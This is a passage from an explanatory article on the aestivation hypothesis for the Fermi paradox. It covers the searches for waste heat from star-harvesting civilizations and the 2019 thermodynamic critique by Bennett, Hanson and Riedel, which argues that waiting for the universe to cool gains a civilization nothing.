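Enforcement also answers gwern's point about evolution, since fast growers cannot take over if guards stop them at the start. But a message takes 326 million years to cross the paper's example supercluster, so local guards would have to apply rules that the civilization set before it spread out. The paper suggests such rules could hold, especially if they were self-enforcing.

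Under this reply, the sky is silent because a single civilization arrived early, took over nearly everything astronomers have searched, kept control of it and forbade visible engineering. Such a civilization would produce the same empty sky whether or not it was waiting for the universe to cool. Aestivation explains why it would protect the fuel, but the ban on catching starlight needs the further precautionary motive.

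In *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong offered a different reason for hiding. A civilization might conceal its advance until it had surrounded its neighbours, so that they could not flee and later develop weapons against it. This explanation applies only to observers in the zone that the civilization's light has reached but its probes have not. That zone makes up about 27 percent of the volume the light has reached if the civilization expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, and only 3 percent at 99 percent. Armstrong agreed that the idea explains the silence only if humanity is in that zone.

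### Searches for harvested starlight

A defector that used starlight for energy would give off waste heat. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that a survey of galaxies, G-HAT, had found some peculiar cases but none that fitted a galaxy-wide civilization. He recalled a sample of 500,000, but the survey's main paper, from 2015, covers about 100,000. The paper rules out only civilizations that turn more than 85 percent of a galaxy's starlight into mid-infrared heat. Heat from a civilization that used a tenth of the light could easily be mistaken for heat from ordinary dust.

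Searches of individual stars can detect smaller harvests, but they cover only part of the Milky Way. Project Hephaistos compared its measurements with more than 6 million models of partly enclosed stars, according to Centauri Dreams' *Seven Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2024). The model shells had temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin and covered 10 to 90 percent of the star. Seven candidates passed every filter. Radio telescopes later resolved a source close to one of them, candidate G, into three compact parts typical of an active galactic nucleus. They found no radio emission from the star itself. A dusty background galaxy probably accounts for that candidate's extra heat, but this doesn't explain the other six.

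The models do not cover colder shells. A complete shell around a Sun-like star would be cooler than 100 kelvin if its radius were more than about 15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Around a red dwarf with a hundredth of the Sun's power, a radius of one and a half times the Earth's distance from the Sun would be enough. Garrett's study covers this colder range.

Heat searches are also poorly suited to finding sleepers who store the energy they collect. Ideal collectors near room temperature could turn more than 90 percent of sunlight into storable energy, so less than a tenth would escape as heat until the civilization woke. Astronomers would have to look for missing light instead. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that a harvested galaxy's mass would still be detectable even if its starlight was not. The stars in the Milky Way and the other visible galaxies are shining, so any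 sleepers who own them are letting most of the light escape.

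## The 2019 critique that waiting gains nothing while resources remain unused

The objections so far concern what sleepers would do while they wait, and assume that waiting multiplies what a joule can do by up to 10^30. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicist Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argue that a civilization has no reason to sleep until it has taken and used everything within its reach. Hanson wrote in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* (2019) that a civilization can use what it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal". Bennett had shown in 1973 that computers can avoid most erasure.

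The resource withdrawn is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible for its energy. Sandberg and colleagues knew that negentropy is the basic resource for computation, but they measured resources in energy because other stores of negentropy seemed to make up only a small part of what nature provides. Bennett and colleagues summarized the 2017 argument in these terms, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair but did not endorse the model they built from it or their conclusion.

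### A model in which waiting pays

The 2017 paper does not specify a model precisely enough to test, so the critics constructed one with four parts:

- a memory tape of N bits, which starts blank and fills with errors as the civilization computes
- a store that can supply a great deal of work but can take in almost no entropy
- an unlimited bath, standing for the cosmic background, whose temperature T falls over time
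- a bit eraser, which uses work to pump entropy from the tape into the bath

The store might have very few possible states and enormous energy gaps between them, since a system with few states can hold little entropy.

A tape of N random bits has entropy Nk ln 2, which can only go into the bath when the tape is blanked. By Landauer's principle, blanking it takes at least NkT ln 2 of work from the store, where T is the bath's temperature, so the same store can blank more tape once the bath has cooled. Within this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right that the civilization should wait.

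### Spending negentropy at any time

The result depends on the unusual store. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that an ordered collection of spins could pay for erasure in place of energy, but they supposed that making one would take work unless a civilization found one "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues answer that the universe is full of untapped systems. Wherever parts of a system are out of equilibrium with each other, the system can take in more entropy. If its entropy is S and the maximum for its energy is S_max, it can absorb the entropy of

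N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

erased bits. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, and the temperature of the background does not enter.

Take two identical blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and let C be the heat capacity of each, the energy that warms it by one kelvin. An ideal engine running between them brings both to 200 kelvin and delivers 100C of work, with C in joules per kelvin. The civilization uses this work to erase bits and puts the resulting heat back into the blocks, which warms them both to 250 kelvin. The blocks now hold as much energy as they did at the start, but their entropy has risen by

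C ln(250/400) + C ln(250/100) ≈ 0.446C.

Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 0.64 C/k erasures, whether the background is at 2.7 kelvin or a trillionth of that.

If the blocks had just touched, they would also have ended at 250 kelvin, but without erasing anything. The blocks' energy alone is therefore a poor measure of what a civilization can do with them. Bennett and colleagues say that the 2017 paper confuses energy with free energy, the part of energy that can do work.

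### A warm reservoir and a cooling background

Once everything that a civilization controls has reached the same temperature, the only difference left to exploit is the one between its possessions and the background. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat leaving a reservoir at temperature T_R into work. Summing this as the reservoir cools down to the bath's temperature, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of erasures:

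N = (C/k ln 2)(β − 1 − ln β),

where C is now the heat capacity of the whole reservoir and β is the ratio of its starting temperature to the bath's. The two blocks, both at 250 kelvin, form a reservoir with twice the heat capacity of one block. In units of C/k for a single block, they allow:

| Background temperature when the civilization acts | Erasures |
|---|---|
| 2.7 kelvin (today) | 251 |
| 0.027 kelvin | 26,700 |
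| 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin (the final temperature) | 2.7 × 10^32 |

The critics call a civilization greedy if it uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears. Such a civilization gets its 251 today and almost nothing afterwards, because its reservoir is then as cold as the background and cools with it. Each small drop ΔT in the background yields erasures in proportion to (ΔT/T)². Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total approaches zero as the steps get smaller. If the background cooled to 0.027 kelvin in steps of 1 percent, the greedy civilization would gain another 0.07, and in steps of 0.1 percent only 0.007.

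The critics agree with Sandberg and colleagues that a patient civilization, which runs its engine once, at the end, gets the full amount available at the final temperature. A civilization that releases its heat into the warm background too early "eats the seed corn".

The formula shows that saving the original temperature difference between the blocks for the colder era gains nothing. Suppose one civilization keeps its blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin until it runs each one against the background. Another immediately uses the difference between the blocks to erase 0.64 C/k bits, then stores both at 250 kelvin. At a background of 2.7 kelvin, the first can erase 251.86 C/k bits. The second can erase 251.22 C/k, which with its earlier 0.64 C/k makes the same total. The totals agree at any background temperature, because the heat from the early erasures never left the blocks.

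### Enclosing the background

According to Bennett and colleagues, even a civilization whose possessions are all at one temperature does not need to wait if it has some matter to spare. It can build a large insulated container that holds only background radiation, and run an engine between its warm reservoir and that radiation. The waste entropy goes into photons that the civilization still controls, so it gives up nothing and can use the enclosed energy again when the universe outside is colder.

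The civilization can repeat this for as long as it can find matter for the walls. The matter can be cold, inert and otherwise useless as a source of negentropy. The civilization may need a great deal of it because the background radiation is so thin. To absorb one joule while warming by 1 percent, the radiation would have to fill a cube about 84 kilometres on a side. Larger containers need less wall per unit of volume, but the critics do not estimate how much material a civilization would use.

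Enclosing today's radiation also gives the civilization only what a bath at 2.7 kelvin allows, which is about 251 C/k for the two blocks. The full future yield of 2.7 × 10^32 C/k still requires a much colder place to put the entropy.

### Why the critique favours taking everything first

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps a civilization only if it controls all accessible matter well enough to prevent any irreversible flow of heat, either within the matter or out to the background. The civilization must also have used up every internal difference, so that its matter is in equilibrium, like the nearly uniform early universe before galaxies formed. Today's universe, with its hot stars and cold clouds, is far from equilibrium.

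The critique therefore makes unclaimed resources harder to explain. A civilization already has a reason to seize matter that is out of equilibrium, and the cooling background gives it a reason to take even inert matter, which can serve as walls. Bennett and colleagues reject the reason for sleeping. Under the dominance argument, civilizations can sleep but should run collectors while they do, so someone who rejects Bennett and colleagues' physics could still expect sleepers to harvest starlight.

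They also apply their argument beyond computing, to a civilization that wants to move matter into particular shapes, as in galaxy-scale art projects. In that case, friction takes the place of computing errors.

It is less clear how much a civilization would gain by being active now. One reader of Hanson's post objected that some heat always leaks, so erasing bits early does leave fewer erasures for later. In the example of the two blocks, the early erasures are worth 0.64 C/k, compared with 2.7 × 10^32 C/k at the end. If the early activity caused an extra one part in 4 × 10^32 of the energy to leak away, the civilization would lose as much as it gained. If it planned to finish at 10^-8 kelvin, the break-even leak would be about one part in 10^11. Bennett and colleagues assume perfect reversibility, and they list the limits of insulation among the problems they have not addressed.

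So a civilization that cared only about its total number of erasures might still postpone most of its computing. But it could not also put off dealing with the stars, because they constantly leak energy into the uncontrolled background. The reader who raised the leakage problem similarly argued that a civilization should stabilize whatever is drifting towards equilibrium before it aestivates, and considered this a better argument against aestivation than the critics' own.

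Storing a star's energy would be difficult. Garrett notes that chemical storage can hold at most about one electronvolt per atom. At that limit, all the atoms in the Earth together could hold only about 16 hours of the Sun's output. Without a much denser way to store energy, a civilization would have to stop the star from burning or let most of its energy escape as heat, and astronomers could look for either.

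Bennett and colleagues end by playfully suggesting that a powerful civilization able to produce dark matter might store most of the universe's mass in that form, since dark matter barely interacts and so gains little entropy. The stars still shining would then be a "grand public art project" that used only a small part of the total mass.

### Slow computing and reversible cooling

In an appendix, the critics add that erasing errors is not the only way a computer uses up negentropy. In a realistic reversible machine, driving each step forward at a finite speed creates something like friction. The entropy this produces is inversely proportional to the time taken. Errors, on the other hand, accumulate the longer a step lasts. If a step takes time τ, its total entropy has the form

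a/τ + bτ,

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. The total is smallest at τ = √(a/b). A civilization short of negentropy should therefore run its machines at a particular slow speed. Hanson accepts that aliens might want to run slowly, but says they should start as soon as possible, and that they would need to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attacks. An active civilization of this kind could still be hard to see, since slow machines give off little heat at any one time.

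Bennett and colleagues reject Sandberg and colleagues' claim that cooling a computer below its surroundings is itself dissipative. A charged battery can power an ideal engine that moves heat from one of two equally warm bodies into the other. Letting the heat flow back through the engine later recharges the battery, so the cooling ties up negentropy without destroying it. Low error rates are therefore a good reason to keep a computer cold, but they do not by themselves justify waiting for the universe to cool.

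This exchange confused some of Hanson's readers. One first thought the critics meant that a civilization could undo an erasure, and later understood them to mean that an erasure uses the same amount of negentropy whenever it happens. Another insisted that cooling is not reversible, because putting entropy into a warm body raises its energy. In the battery example, that energy stays in the warm body, where the engine can still use it, so the objection holds only to the extent that real equipment leaks energy.

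### Limits that the critics admit

Bennett and colleagues treat the universe as an ordinary thermodynamic system beside a cooling heat bath. They leave out the growing volume of space and the falling density of the background. They warn that the bath may be effectively finite, because a limited region of space gives access to a limited number of photon states. They add that a finite bath could undermine both the 2017 argument and their own rebuttal.

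The problem is severe near the final temperature. Thermal radiation at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin has a typical wavelength of about 10^27 metres, slightly more than the width of the observable universe, so a region of any ordinary size would contain almost none of it. Exchanging heat with such a thin background would also be extremely slow. A tiny photon mass could interfere as well. Bennett and colleagues calculate that a mass of around 10^-35 electronvolts would matter at such temperatures, while experiments exclude only masses above 10^-18 electronvolts.

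They also set aside the finite size of atoms. One of them explained in a comment on Hanson's post that classical thermodynamics treats atoms as infinitely small and lets systems exchange energy in arbitrarily small amounts. These gaps make the enormous multiplier more doubtful, but they matter less for the claim about negentropy available today. That claim requires only controllable systems out of equilibrium and doesn't depend on the state of the background in a trillion years.

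### Responses up to 2026

In April 2019, Wiblin and Harris added a note to their interview with Sandberg saying that the new paper "strongly disputed" the theory. On LessWrong, *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* asked which side was right. One reply declined to argue with Bennett about thermodynamics. Another doubted that the universe would simply keep cooling, and added that a civilization might need its computations early to influence what the universe does. A third answered that the resources of one star system are probably enough for that.

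A longer exchange followed *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, another LessWrong post, which calculates that the Sun's output could power 1.47 × 10^49 erasures a second at the temperature of today's cosmic background. One commenter cited the 2017 paper to show that waiting would allow far more, and a second called that paper wrong for the reasons Bennett and colleagues give. The first replied that the critique only means the same advantage is available without waiting. This goes further than the critics' formulas, which show that early use does not reduce what can be computed later, but not that all of the later computation could be done now. The first commenter rejected aestivation as a solution to the Fermi paradox anyway, because a civilization would start by seizing all the matter it could reach and storing it less wastefully than nature does.

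A reader of Hanson's post asked whether a civilization could use a supermassive black hole as a heat sink. The Milky Way's central black hole, about four million times as massive as the Sun, has a temperature of roughly 1.5 × 10^-14 kelvin. In principle, a joule of heat dropped into it could carry away the entropy from erasing about 2 × 10^14 times as many bits as a joule released into today's background radiation. But the civilization would lose access to that energy for far longer than the trillion-year wait, so this use would not be free in the critics' sense.

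Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, allows for both kinds of sink. The number of irreversible operations a civilization can perform each second is at most

Ṡ/(k ln 2),

where Ṡ is the rate at which it can dispose of entropy. Gurses counts black holes among the possible sinks and, citing Bennett and colleagues, stocks of low-entropy matter. There is also a lifetime limit. A civilization confined to a single region bounded by the cosmic horizon can perform about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations in all, whichever sink it uses. This supports the critics' way of accounting for entropy, although it does not settle how many of those operations a civilization could carry out before the universe cools.

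Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply to the critique. Later authors mostly mention the dispute in passing. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes that critics have attacked aestivation on thermodynamic grounds and for the opportunities it would waste. Garrett cites the 2019 paper as disputing the case for waiting. He leaves the question open because his proposed search looks for working infrastructure, and even an aestivating civilization would need some.
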